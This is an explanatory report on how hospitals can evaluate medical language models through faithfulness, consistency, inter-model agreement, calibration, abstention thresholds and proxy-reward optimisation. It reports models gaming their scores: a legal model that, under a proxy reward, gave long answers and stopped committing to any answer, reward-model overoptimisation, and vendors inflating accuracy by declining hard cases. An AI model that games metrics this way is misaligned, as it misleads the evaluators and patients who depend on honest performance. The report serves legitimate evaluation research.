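DeepSeek-R1, which has the highest faithfulness score, passes the gate, but so does MiniMax, which has the lowest. GPT-4o-mini fails because its accuracy is one point too low, even though its faithfulness score is almost twice MiniMax's. Requiring candidates to agree with another good model would not exclude MiniMax, which matches MedGemma on 94% of questions, the highest agreement of any pair.

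GPT-4o-mini's rejection depends on how the hospital counts correct answers. Elsewhere in the paper, Bolla and colleagues count 124 of the model's 150 answers as correct, or 83%, which would pass. The paper does not explain why the two figures differ, but one may be an average over ten runs and the other a count of single answers. MiniMax passes on either figure.

Admitting MiniMax is a mistake only if its low faithfulness score reflects a real defect, and the score has several problems.

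### How much of the score could be noise

A model that answers with some randomness may answer the same question differently the second time. Suppose a model gives one answer in 70% of runs and another in 30%, and removing a concept has no effect. Two independent runs differ with probability 1 − 0.7² − 0.3² = 0.42, so 42% of re-queries would appear to show that the concept mattered. If the split is 96/4, only 8% would. A less consistent model therefore gets a higher faithfulness score by chance alone, which could produce the negative correlation that Bolla and colleagues report.

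Chance can also make wrong answers look more faithful than correct ones. Suppose a model answers a question correctly in 90% of runs, and removal again has no effect. Then 10% of re-queries will differ from a correct first answer, while at least 90% will differ from a wrong one.

The size of this effect depends on the *temperature*, the setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words. Bolla and colleagues used a temperature of 0.7 for the ten repeated runs but do not state one for the re-queries. A temperature of zero would have removed most of the randomness, but a low nonzero temperature might not have. *Evaluating Small Open LLMs for Medical Question Answering* (2026) found that the text of answers still varied substantially between runs at 0.2.

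If the re-queries also ran at 0.7, the published consistency figures limit how much chance could have contributed. For a given consistency, two runs disagree most often when the less common answers are spread evenly over the other four options. The last column below assumes this worst case, with a small correction because consistency was measured over only ten runs.

| Model | Answers changed by removing a concept | Answers changed by paraphrase | Most that chance could change |
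|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 33% | 14% | 17% |
| MedGemma | 23% | 10% | 9% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 25% | 16% | 17% |
| MiniMax | 13% | 14% | 19% |
| GLM-4.7 | 28% | 30% | 34% |
| OpenBioLLM | 28% | 51% | 50% |

For MiniMax, GLM-4.7 and OpenBioLLM, harmless paraphrasing changed answers at least as often as removing a supposedly important concept, and chance alone could explain all the changes. For the other three models, removing the concept changed answers more often than paraphrasing did or chance would. Subtracting the paraphrase rate from the removal rate leaves 19 percentage points for DeepSeek-R1, 13 for MedGemma and 9 for GPT-4o-mini. By this rough correction, the two most faithful models, DeepSeek-R1 and MedGemma, both passed the gate, while removal had no measurable effect on MiniMax.

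Paraphrasing is an imperfect control, since it rewrites the whole question while removal may delete only a few words. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) found that a small Llama model changed 6% of its answers on one medical triage task when harmless paraphrasing altered 5% of the text, and 14% when it altered 60%. They therefore recommend using paraphrases that change about as much text as the edit being tested.

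The same study shows that an uncontrolled comparison can mislead. When Yang and colleagues swapped the patient's gender in 919 MedQA cases, DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer in 14.9% of them. It also changed its answer in 14.1% of cases when one sentence was paraphrased, so the swap gave no clear evidence of sensitivity to gender.

Repeating the original question isn't a sufficient control either. In a separate experiment with two Llama models, Yang and colleagues tested 24 combinations of edit, task and model. In 14 of them, the edit had a larger effect than random variation between runs, but in 12 of those 14 the effect was no larger than that of a matched paraphrase. Their method can still detect a strong effect. When they asked whether the patient was male, swapping the gender changed 87% of one model's answers and 96% of the other's. To be convincing, the faithfulness test would need repeated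 runs of the original question, a matched paraphrase and the question with the concept removed.

### Redundant clues and random answers

The faithfulness score can also be too low. Suppose a model diagnoses a heart attack from a patient's crushing chest pain, typical heart tracing and raised cardiac enzymes. If any two of these findings are enough, removing one never changes the answer, so the model scores zero even though it named exactly what it used. The score measures whether each concept is necessary on its own, which is stricter than measuring whether the model relied on it. Bolla and colleagues acknowledge that redundant cues can distort the result and suggest removing several concepts at once.

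MiniMax's average score was 0.035 on easy questions and 0.382 on hard ones, and Bolla and colleagues attribute the difference to shortcuts on easy questions. But easy questions may also contain more clues that are each enough to give the answer, and answers to hard questions may vary more between runs. The hard group also had only 23 questions. Redundant clues might also explain why removing a cited symptom changed the answer only 19.2% of the time, compared with 31.8% for anatomical findings, since a case often describes several symptoms of one disease.

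A high score is not necessarily good either, because random answers also produce one. A model that chose among the five options at random would change its answer in 80% of re-queries, whatever the researchers removed. It would score 0.80, more than twice DeepSeek-R1's score, but its accuracy would be 20%. A gate that ranked models by this score would already place OpenBioLLM above MedGemma, and a vendor could raise a model's score by making its answers more random. The score would therefore fail as a target, though it may help evaluators find explanations that need checking.

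It also examines only the concepts a model cites, so it misses any influence the explanation leaves out. In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) tested for both problems by comparing how much each concept affected the answer with how often the explanations mentioned it. They used 30 MedQA questions and collected 50 responses to each version of a question, to compare the distribution of answers before and after removing a concept. The correlation between effect and mention, which would be 1 for a fully faithful model, was 0.50 for GPT-3.5, 0.34 for GPT-4o and 0.30 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with intervals too wide to rank the three.

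In one of these questions, a young woman with signs of an eating disorder collapses at cheerleading practice. Her mental state on arrival had the largest effect on Claude's answers, but its explanations never mentioned it. They almost always mentioned her vital signs, which had much less effect. This is better evidence of unfaithful explanations than a single changed answer. However, Matton and colleagues had no paraphrase control, and their method can fail when concepts are correlated.

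### What survives of the study's conclusions

Several figures in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* conflict. The paper reports an average faithfulness score of 0.233, but the six models' scores average 0.25. The scores for correct and incorrect answers, weighted by the number of each, also average 0.25. MiniMax has the highest consistency in one table, at 0.93, but another table lists it at 0.91 and MedGemma at 0.96. DeepSeek-R1's explanation stability is 0.66 in one place and 0.59 in another.

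The paper also marks MedGemma's difference between correct and incorrect answers as significant, but a note describes it as not significant. The same note attributes OpenBioLLM's non-significant result to a small number of incorrect answers, although OpenBioLLM had 61, the most of any model. These conflicts don't reverse the main findings, but small differences between models deserve little weight.

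The finding that most cited concepts were not individually necessary still holds, because noise would usually have inflated the score. The contrast between MiniMax and MedGemma also holds to some extent. MiniMax is less consistent, so noise should have given it the higher score, yet it scored 0.13 and MedGemma 0.23. Two models can therefore pass the same gate and differ in how much their answers depend on the evidence they cite. It is unknown whether this difference makes MiniMax worse for patients. It could be using shortcuts or citing several findings that each support the answer.

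Noise could produce both correlations, so the study does not establish that consistency or correctness makes explanations less faithful. It also offers a hospital little evidence on whether consistent answers are more likely to be right, which is what the tutorial for clinicians uses consistency to judge. In Bolla and colleagues' results, the most consistent model is the most accurate, and the two least consistent models are the least accurate.

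### Whether consistent answers are more often correct

An answer is usually more likely to be correct if the same model repeats it when asked again. In *Assessing the Accuracy and Reliability of Large Language Models in Psychiatry*, Hanss, Sarma and colleagues (2025) asked three models 150 psychiatry questions ten times each. Consistency correlated with correctness at 0.68 for GPT-4 and 0.59 for GPT-4o, but only 0.34 for the older GPT-3.5. GPT-4 gave the same answer all ten times on 90% of the questions it got right and 25% of those it got wrong. It was right on 84% of questions overall, so about 95% of the answers it repeated all ten times were correct, compared with about 42% of the others.

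The runs were not independent, however, because from the second run onwards Hanss and colleagues showed the model its earlier answers to encourage variation. Keeping the same answer under these conditions is therefore somewhat different from repeating it in independent runs.

*Performance of the Large Language Models* reports similar results from a Chinese nursing exam that each model took only twice. DeepSeek V3 repeated its answer on 206 of 237 questions, and 192 of the repeated answers (93%) were correct. GPT-4o repeated 166 answers, of which 142 (86%) were correct. A service called Sider Fusion repeated slightly more, 169, but only 126 of them (75%) were correct. Choosing between GPT-4o and Sider Fusion by consistency would therefore favour Sider Fusion, even though its repeated answers were less often correct.

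In *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs*, Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2025) found larger reversals. They asked small models each of 1,273 MedQA questions ten times and counted an answer as consistent if it appeared at least nine times. At a temperature of 0.3, Mistral-7B-Instruct was consistent on 79% of questions and Llama3-8B on 72%. But only 29% of Mistral's consistent answers were correct, compared with 53% of Llama's.

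Consistency can also be too common to be useful. On a general-knowledge benchmark, Pinhanez and colleagues tested three larger models at the same temperature and found them consistent on 96%, 98% and 99% of questions. Their accuracies were 83%, 81% and 70%, so the most consistent model was the least accurate. Three models are too few to show a general pattern, but all three would have passed a 95% consistency threshold.

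*Prompt Sensitivity and Answer Consistency of Small Open-Source Language Models* (2026) varied the wording of clinical questions. Gemma 2 was the most consistent model but the least accurate, with 33% to 43.5% of answers correct across three datasets. Llama 3.2 was the most accurate overall, at 49% to 65%, but only moderately consistent.

*The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (Mancoridis and Hitzig, 2026) defines consistency differently, as whether a model, after producing an output to meet a criterion, also classifies that output as meeting it. The paper compares ten models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, on a set of medical errors that physicians had confirmed. Models with higher consistency reproduced more of these errors, even after adjustment for MedQA accuracy (p = 0.036). Within a single model, consistency on a topic did not predict errors on that topic (p = 0.66).

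Their result depends heavily on one of the twelve consistency tests, which checks whether a model will endorse an answer with incomplete reasoning. A model that tends to approve whatever it reads would do well on this test, and Mancoridis and Hitzig acknowledge that they could not fully separate this tendency from consistency. The finding is therefore a weak basis for preferring inconsistent models.

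These studies provide better support for using consistency to decide which of one model's answers need checking than for using it to choose between models. A hospital that used it to select answers for checking would still need to test the method on its own cases. *A statistical framework for evaluating the repeatability and reproducibility* found that responses varied less for real patients with undiagnosed diseases than for licensing-exam questions, so a threshold set on exam questions may not suit patients.

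### What agreement between models adds

Answers are also more likely to be correct when different models agree on them. In *Fusion-Augmented Large Language Models* (2025), diagnoses on which GPT-4 and Claude 3 agreed were correct 91.3% of the time in one dataset and 77.6% in another. *Agentic retrieval-augmented reasoning reshapes collective reliability under model variability* (2026) reports a strong correlation on radiology questions between how many models agreed and how many were right. However, when the models could search for information, more of them sometimes agreed on a wrong answer.

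Bolla and colleagues argue that models can also agree for different reasons, since pairs of models shared only 8.8% of cited concepts. This figure is the number of concepts that appear on both lists divided by the total number of distinct concepts across the two, so two lists of five with one concept in common overlap by 1/9, or 11%. But a single model's lists for the same question overlapped by only 3% to 13% between runs, averaging about 7%. Lists from different models therefore overlapped at least as much as lists from the same model. The paper describes no step for matching synonyms, so "cardiac anomalies" and "single overriding great vessel" may count as different concepts. The low overlap may therefore reflect differences in wording more than in reasoning.

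A more serious problem with agreement is that models can make the same errors. In the paper, MedGemma answered 133 of the 150 questions correctly and MiniMax 128, and they agreed on 141 (94%). If the agreement rate and the counts refer to the same answers, at most 128 of the shared answers can be correct, so both models chose the same wrong option on at least 13 of the 17 questions MedGemma got wrong. When the two agreed, they were right at most 91% of the time, compared with 89% for MedGemma alone. Some of the shared errors could be mistakes in the answer key, but a second opinion from MiniMax would still have added very little.

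*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that this problem is more widespread. When two models both answered wrongly, they were more likely to choose the same wrong answer if they came from the same developer, shared a base architecture, or were both individually accurate. A hospital that picks its second model for high accuracy may therefore get one that tends to make the same mistakes as the first, which is the problem of shared shortcuts described earlier for combined metrics.

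Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how shared errors affect panels of models that judge other models' output. The errors of their ten judges had an average correlation of 0.21. If every pair has the same correlation ρ, then N judges provide as much information as N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent ones, which is about 3.5 for this panel. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise this above 1/0.21, or about 4.8. In up to 28% of comparisons, a test that ignored the shared errors found one system significantly better than another, but a test that accounted for them did not.

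Medical researchers often use language models to judge other models, with little outside checking. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (Li, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 49 healthcare studies that did this. Thirteen involved no human experts, and 27 used only models from the GPT family as judges. If the judge and the model under test share a gap in medical knowledge, the judge will mark the resulting errors as correct, and a high rate of agreement will not reveal them.

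*No-Harm-Jury* (Puertas Gallardo and Ceresa, 2026) uses five models from different families to reduce this risk. Each model rates a medical answer for seven kinds of harm, such as false information or loss of privacy, and the system takes the median rating for each kind. The median prevents one extreme rating from deciding the result, but it does not protect against an error that three models share. One of the five, Ministral-14B, also generated the answers under review, and its rating was among those that most often became the median.

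## Confidence scores and calibration as admission criteria

Besides repeating a question or asking a second model, a hospital can look at how confident a model is in its answer. The checklist in the opening example counted high confidence in a model's favour. Whether that is justified depends on which of three things the hospital means by confidence.

- A *computed probability* comes from the calculation that produces the answer. A language model works out a probability for every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. On a multiple-choice question, a developer can therefore read off the probability of the letter the model chose.
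- *Stated confidence* is a number the model writes when someone asks how sure it is, such as 90 out of 100. The model generates this number as text, so it need not match the computed probability.
- *Fluency* is the impression of certainty that a reader gets from polished, professional prose.

*From Black-Box Confidence to Measurable Trust in Clinical AI* (Zabolotnii, Holinko and Antonenko, 2026) uses the term "black-box confidence" for trust based on how fluent and confident an answer sounds. It cites research in which both patients and clinicians overrated confident, well-written answers. An evaluator can compare a model's confidence scores with how often it is right, but fluency provides no such number to check.

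### Calibration and the two example models

If a model is calibrated, 30% of the patients to whom it gives a 30% risk turn out to be ill. The usual measure of calibration is the *expected calibration error* (ECE). The evaluator sorts the cases into bins by probability, often ten bins of equal width, and finds the gap in each bin between the average probability and the observed frequency. The ECE is the average gap, weighted by the number of cases in each bin:

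ECE = Σ (cases in bin ÷ all cases) × |observed frequency − average probability|

Suppose a hospital tests two models on 1,000 patients, 100 of whom are ill. Model A estimates a 10% risk for every patient. Model B estimates 60% for 200 patients and 5% for the other 800.

| Model | Patients | Predicted risk | Ill | Observed frequency | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | 10% | 100 | 10% | 0 |
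| B, higher-risk group | 200 | 60% | 90 | 45% | 0.15 |
| B, lower-risk group | 800 | 5% | 10 | 1.25% | 0.0375 |

Model A has an ECE of zero but doesn't distinguish between patients, so its AUROC is 0.5, the same as guessing. Model B has an ECE of 0.2 × 0.15 + 0.8 × 0.0375 = 0.06. Its AUROC is 0.89, and doctors who examined only its higher-risk group would find 90 of the 100 ill patients. A gate that required an ECE below 0.05 would admit A and reject B. A vendor could get almost any model through this gate by replacing all its predictions with the average risk among past patients.

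The *Brier score* is harder to satisfy in this way. It is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the patient is ill and 0 if not. Lower scores are better. Model A scores 0.090 and model B scores 0.065, so B does better on this measure despite its worse calibration.

### What recalibration can repair

Model B's calibration is easy to correct. If past patients show the same pattern, the hospital can replace 60% with 45% and 5% with 1.25%. This *recalibration* reduces the ECE to zero and the Brier score to 0.059. The AUROC stays at 0.89, because the new numbers put the patients in the same order. Recalibration can't help model A, because every patient would still get the same number.

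Moving the alarm threshold can have a similar effect. *SUP-MIMIC* (2026), a benchmark of clinical diagnosis, found that models tended to classify sick patients as healthy at the default threshold of 0.5. GPT-4o detected 52% of the sick patients at that threshold and 65% at a slightly lower one. Lowering the threshold helped because GPT-4o's confidence scores already separated sick from healthy patients fairly well, with an AUROC of about 0.83.

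*Just how sure are you?* (2026) applied several calibration methods to two small models that answer questions about medical images. Even after calibration, the models' stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones no better than chance on MedXpertQA, a difficult benchmark that requires several steps of clinical reasoning. Recalibration also needs recent outcomes from similar patients, and the correction can become inaccurate after deployment.

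### How well confidence separates right from wrong answers

In exam studies, the confidence score is the estimated probability that the model's answer is correct. The AUROC is then the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one.

*Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2025) found that token probabilities predicted whether a model's answer was correct much better than its stated confidence did. The study tested nine models on 2,522 questions from the US medical licensing exam. The AUROC of stated confidence ranged from 0.51 for Phi-3-Mini to 0.70 for GPT-4o, while token probabilities reached 0.71 and 0.87 for the same two models. GPT-3.5 typically stated a confidence of 100 but answered only about 60% of the questions correctly.

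*Benchmarking the Confidence of Large Language Models in Answering Clinical Questions* (Omar, Agbareia and colleagues, 2025) also found that stated confidence differed little between right and wrong answers. Across 12 models and 1,965 questions, no model's average confidence was more than six percentage points higher when it was right than when it was wrong. GPT-4o averaged 64% when right and 59% when wrong. Qwen2-7B was slightly more confident when wrong. It answered only 46% of questions correctly, but its average confidence was higher than GPT-4o's, so an admission criterion that rewarded high confidence would have ranked it above GPT-4o.

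Newer models are better calibrated on average. In *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models*, Boie, Reis and colleagues (2026) asked six models 100 questions in each of 20 specialties. The questions came from MedMCQA, a benchmark based on Indian medical entrance exams.

| Model | Accuracy | ECE of stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.6% | 0.060 |
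| GPT-5 | 91.1% | 0.063 |
| GPT-5-mini | 88.6% | 0.091 |
| GPT-5-nano | 84.6% | 0.092 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 90.4% | 0.094 |
| GPT-4o | 85.7% | 0.127 |

Gemini 2.5 was the second most accurate model but had the second-worst calibration. The average error varied by specialty, from 0.041 for skin disease to 0.141 for social and preventive medicine, so a model with a good overall figure could still be overconfident in one specialty.

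Small samples probably account for part of each figure. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model gives all 100 answers in a specialty a confidence of 90%. Chance variation in the share it gets right is enough to produce an average ECE of about 0.024. If the answers are instead split equally among four bins with similar accuracy, that average roughly doubles. A fixed limit such as 0.05 therefore means little unless the hospital also specifies the number of cases and bins.

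Good calibration on ordinary questions may not carry over to multiple-choice questions that omit the right answer. In *When Confidence Fails*, Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026) tested five models on 500 MedMCQA questions. GPT-5 had an accuracy of 83%, an average stated confidence of 81% and an ECE of 0.040. They then replaced the correct option with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer". GPT-5 chose this option for only 19% of the questions, and its average confidence fell only to 69%. GPT-4o chose it for 38% but gave a wrong answer with high confidence on 43% of questions, compared with 19% for GPT-5. The test is somewhat unfair, because a model may have enough information to know the answer but not find it among the options.

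Models' confidence ratings can also be poor when they diagnose from images. In *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images*, Dolphin and Knowles (2026) asked Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4o-mini to diagnose 78 cases and rate their confidence from one to five. The ratings were too high and at most weakly related to case difficulty, so Dolphin and Knowles advise against using confidence thresholds in clinics. Their sample was small and consisted mostly of harder cases. Medical specialisation doesn't reliably help. On *DDX-TRACE* (2026), a diagnostic benchmark, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro were the best at distributing probability among possible diagnoses, while several medically adapted models scored below zero.

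*Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026) reports more favourable results. In most conditions, the model it tested was right in every trial but stated a confidence of 75% to 85%, so overall it was too cautious. The exception was a condition that mixed signs of Alzheimer-type disease and depression, where the model was right in four of nine trials but its confidence averaged 73%. Nine trials are very few, but a hospital that sees many such patients would learn little about this overconfidence from the overall average.

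### Answering only above a threshold

A hospital can accept only the answers where a model's confidence is above a threshold and refer the rest to a clinician, instead of judging the model by its average confidence. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) traces this idea to Chow, who in 1970 derived rules for weighing errors against the loss from rejecting a case. In a simple version, the model should answer if its chance of being wrong, multiplied by the loss from an error, is less than the loss from a referral. If an error is ten times as bad as a referral, the threshold is 90%. The rule works as intended only if the model's probabilities are calibrated.

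Freyer, Glauert and colleagues (2026) show how differently the same threshold can work across models in *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions*. They tested 13 *decision models*, which choose from a fixed list of answers and return a probability for each, on 1,273 MedQA questions. One uses the service that OpenAI made generally available on 22 October 2026, announced in *Build more responsive apps with the Decisions API*. The table shows the results for four models at a threshold of 0.90.

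| Model | Questions answered | Errors | Accuracy on answered questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| JEV | 877 | 15 | 98.3% |
| GPT-6 Luna Decisions | 979 | 26 | 97.3% |
| Kev 4B | 199 | 6 | 97.0% |
| Solar Decide Flash | 752 | 96 | 87.2% |

Kev 4B had the lowest accuracy of the 13 models, 67.7%, when it answered every question. With the threshold, its measured accuracy rose to 97.0% because it answered only the 16% of questions on which it was most confident. This was higher than Luna Decisions' 89.1% without a threshold, but Kev 4B gave only 193 correct answers, compared with 1,134 from Luna Decisions. A vendor could raise a weak model's measured accuracy in the same way by letting it decline difficult patients.

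A threshold can also withhold too many correct answers. JEV's threshold removes 134 of its 149 errors, but also 262 correct answers. In *Decision and System One models in rheumatology* (2026), GPT-6 Luna was underconfident on Spanish specialty-training questions, and a threshold of 0.90 withheld 37 answers, only three of which were wrong. Luna's ECE was 0.049 in Spanish and 0.062 in English, so a limit of 0.05 would have admitted it in Spanish but not in English.

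The hospital therefore needs to set the threshold for each model on its own cases. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) proposes using a separate calibration set of cases with known answers. For each possible threshold, the method calculates an upper confidence bound on the error rate among accepted answers. It then chooses the threshold that accepts the most answers while keeping this bound below the hospital's limit. The bound matters because an observed error rate can be low by luck. JEV's rate was 1.7%, but its 95% interval extends to 2.8%, so these data wouldn't satisfy a limit of 2%. The guarantee holds only if future patients resemble those in the calibration set.

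Some systems let the model decide when to decline to answer. In *Knowing When to Abstain* (2026), Machcha, Yerra and colleagues found that even very accurate models often failed to abstain when uncertain. Adding an explicit option to abstain helped, while larger models and more elaborate prompts made little difference. Referring cases to clinicians also carries risk. *OmniMed-Jev* (2026) cites an experiment in which clinicians who learned that a model had abstained missed more diagnoses than clinicians working without a model.

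### Training that led a legal model to stop answering

Training can also make a model stop answering, regardless of how difficult the cases are. In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, a small language model, on 476 yes-or-no legal questions of 16 types and held out another 84. They rewarded it for citing cases (weight 1.0), using legal terms (0.7) and writing at length (0.3), but not for answering correctly.

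On the 84 held-out questions, the untrained model was right in 54.2% of the answers it gave. After training, it answered five of the 84 and got one right. Sahoo and Shenk also tested the model on 320 new questions. The share it answered fell from 90.0% to 10.9%, and its accuracy over all questions fell from 50.0% to 7.2%. The average response grew from 107 to 193 words. In one example, the untrained model correctly replied "Answer: Yes", while the trained model explained the contract clause at length without giving an answer.

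Sahoo and Shenk argue that a non-committal policy is optimal under such a reward. Their proof shows that long responses without an answer score higher than short responses with one. But a long response that also gives an answer can score just as high, so the reward alone doesn't explain why the answers disappeared.

A length limit may explain the model's failure to commit to an answer. The model had to put its answer on the last line, and the researchers cut off every response at 256 tokens. The reward for length kept rising up to about 308 words, more than fits within that limit. In the second half of training, responses averaged 250 tokens, so many probably ended before the model reached its answer. Sahoo and Shenk acknowledge that they can't distinguish the effect of truncation from a learned preference for not committing, and that a test with a higher limit could. They also used only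 one model and one training run.

Under either explanation, a gate based only on the answers given could miss the failure. On the larger set, accuracy among answered questions rose from 55.6% to 65.7%, but this increase is based on about 35 answers and could be due to chance.

### What proper scoring rules and coverage add

Confidence measures work better when the gate rewards honest probabilities and counts the cases a model declines. A *proper scoring rule* gives the best expected score to a forecaster who reports the true probability. The Brier score has this property. If a patient's true risk is p and the model reports q, the expected score is:

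p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The second term doesn't depend on the reported risk, and the first is zero only if q equals p. Reporting a 45% risk as 60% therefore adds 0.0225 to the expected score. The rule also penalises a model that gives everyone the average risk when it could have told patients apart, which is why model A scores worse than model B.

A hospital still needs to compare a model's Brier score with a baseline on the same patients. If only 1% of patients are ill, a model that gives everyone a 1% risk scores 0.0099, which looks excellent but contains no information about individuals. The hospital could require a model to beat this constant prediction by a set margin. The Brier score also penalizes underestimating an ill patient's risk as much as overestimating a healthy patient's risk by the same amount, so the hospital must weigh the harms of missed illnesses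 and false alarms separately.

A proper scoring rule can also discourage skipped questions. If the evaluator treats a missing answer to a yes-or-no question as a probability of 50%, that answer gets a Brier score of 0.25, where lower is better. A calibrated model's probabilities have an expected score of at most 0.25, so skipping a question never improves its expected score.

*Coverage* is the share of cases a model answers, and reporting it beside accuracy exposes the weakness of a model like Kev 4B. In *Teaching LLMs to Recommend and Defer in Underrepresented Epilepsy Care* (2026), for example, a system that recommends epilepsy drugs was 97% accurate in one group of patients when it answered 14% of cases, and 94% accurate when it answered 33%. A clinic can then decide whether three points of accuracy are worth referring 86% of patients instead of 67%.

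A hospital can also use both figures to compare models by total penalty points. Suppose an error adds ten points, a referral adds one, and clinicians handle every referred case correctly. At the 0.90 threshold, the total over the 1,273 questions in Freyer and colleagues' test is 546 for JEV, 554 for Luna Decisions and 1,134 for Kev 4B. The total for Solar Decide Flash is 1,481, which is worse than the 1,273 points for referring every question to a clinician.

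## Experiments and safety tests in which models are optimised against a score

The legal model that stopped answering came from a single training run. Measuring more generally how optimisation affects quality requires trusted judgements of a very large number of outputs, and collecting that many from humans is too expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI therefore used a second AI model in place of human judges.

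### A learned reward and a gold reward

AI companies commonly train a reward model on people's choices between pairs of answers, and then optimise a language model to score well on it. In their experiment, Gao and colleagues replaced the people with a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which labelled the answer it scored higher as the better one in each of 100,000 pairs. They used 90% of these labels to train smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against one of the small reward models. They also recorded the large model's score, which they called the *gold* reward, but did not use it in the optimisation.

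The researchers optimised against the proxy score in two ways. In *best-of-n sampling*, the language model generates n answers and the researchers keep the one with the highest proxy score. In *reinforcement learning*, training repeatedly adjusts the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The researchers measured how far each method had moved the model by its *KL divergence* from the original, which is zero if every answer is as likely as before and grows as the probabilities move apart. For best-of-n sampling it equals ln n − (n − 1)/n, or about 5.9 when n is 1,000.

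Under both methods the proxy score kept rising, while the gold reward rose at first and then fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the gold reward followed these formulas:

- best-of-n sampling: d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: d(α − β ln d)

The constant α sets how fast quality improves at first, and β sets how strongly further optimisation counteracts the improvement. In the first formula, quality peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. In the second, it returns to its starting level at about 2.7 times the peak distance.

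In practice, these ratios correspond to very different amounts of extra optimisation. The KL divergence of best-of-n sampling grows only with the logarithm of n, so if quality peaked when choosing the best of 100 answers, the gain would not disappear until n reached about 5 million. In reinforcement learning, d grows roughly in proportion to the number of training steps, so a gain that peaked after 1,000 steps would disappear after about 2,700, if the formula holds that far.

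Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using results up to n = 1,000 and then tested it up to n = 60,000, where it still predicted the gold reward well. They argue that independent, normally distributed errors could not have caused the decline in gold reward, since such errors only slow the gains, as in the earlier example of choosing among 20 candidates. They attribute most of the decline to extremal failure, in which optimisation produced answers so unlike the reward model's training data that its scores were no longer reliable.

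Larger reward models and more training data both improved gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models barely beat chance. A larger language model gained less from optimisation, but its quality peaked at almost the same KL divergence. Developers often add a penalty for moving far from the original model. In this experiment, the penalty had the same effect as stopping early and did not improve the gold score at a given distance. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings.

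A developer who saw only the proxy score could not have told that quality had peaked. The experiment may also understate the problem, because its gold reward is a model's judgement. People sometimes prefer an answer that only appears to be what they wanted, and the design leaves out this source of error.

### How much optimisation the data can support

Some methods train a model directly on preference data, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same kind of decline with these methods. With GPT-4's preferences as the measure of quality, the reinforcement-learning formula fitted the results with half the error of a quadratic curve. Correcting for answer length, a well-known shortcut, did not prevent the decline and may have made it worse.

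Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, studied how the amount of preference data limits the gain. They assume that the quality of possible answers follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. If K is the permitted KL divergence, M the number of comparisons, and p the share of all answers that are relevant to a given question, then the expected gain in quality is at most

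σ√(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}).

The second term in the brackets comes from the limited number of answers in the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, of which about 2pM are relevant to the question. The data contain no information about any other answer, so the optimised model can do no better than pick the best of those 2pM. The best of N draws from a normal distribution exceeds the mean by at most σ√(2 ln N), which is also why the selection tax grows slowly.

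According to this bound, raising K beyond about ln(pM) gains nothing. The bound levels off but doesn't fall, so it doesn't predict the decline that Gao and colleagues observed.

To test the effect of the amount of training data, M, Aouad and colleagues used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters and trained proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. They varied M from 600 to 300,000 and recorded the highest gold reward that best-of-n sampling reached on 128 new questions. For the smallest proxy, a curve based on √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 57.1% for a straight line in M. Over that range, M increased 500-fold but √(ln M) increased by only 40%.

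The exact form of the curve is less certain than these figures suggest. A curve based on ln M explained 99.0% for the same proxy, and with noisy labels it fitted slightly better than √(ln M). The larger proxies supported √(ln M) more clearly when the labels had no noise. The researchers found each peak using the gold reward, which a developer would not have. They did not test human preferences, and they selected or reweighted finished answers instead of training a language model. Their result gives developers a reason to optimise less when they have little data, but not a way to find the right stopping point from the proxy alone.

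### Equal test scores and different behaviour

Training can also go wrong when nobody over-optimises a score. Developers usually test a model on *held-out* data, which comes from the same source as the training data but was not used in training. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure *underspecified* if it can produce many different models that do equally well on held-out data.

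Suppose a hospital trains ten models to detect eye disease in photographs of the retina, using the same images and settings and changing only the random seed, a number that determines the model's initial parameters and other random parts of training. All ten reach an AUROC of 0.90 on held-out photographs. One model may have learned to detect damaged blood vessels, while another relies partly on a brightness pattern from the hospital's camera. On photographs from another clinic's camera, the ten models' AUROCs might range from 0.75 to 0.89. The hospital can't tell from the held-out scores which models will do worse there.

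D'Amour and colleagues looked for this problem with *stress tests*, which check behaviour that an ordinary held-out test does not cover. They describe three types:

- A *stratified* test compares results across groups, such as patients with different skin types.
- A *shifted* test uses data that differ from the training data in a specific way, such as images from a different instrument.
- A *contrastive* test changes one feature of a single case and checks whether the output changes when it should not.

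Researchers trained models that differed only in arbitrary choices such as the random seed, and compared their stress-test results. Models with equivalent performance on held-out data had different stress-test results in every application the researchers studied, including medical imaging and prediction from electronic health records.

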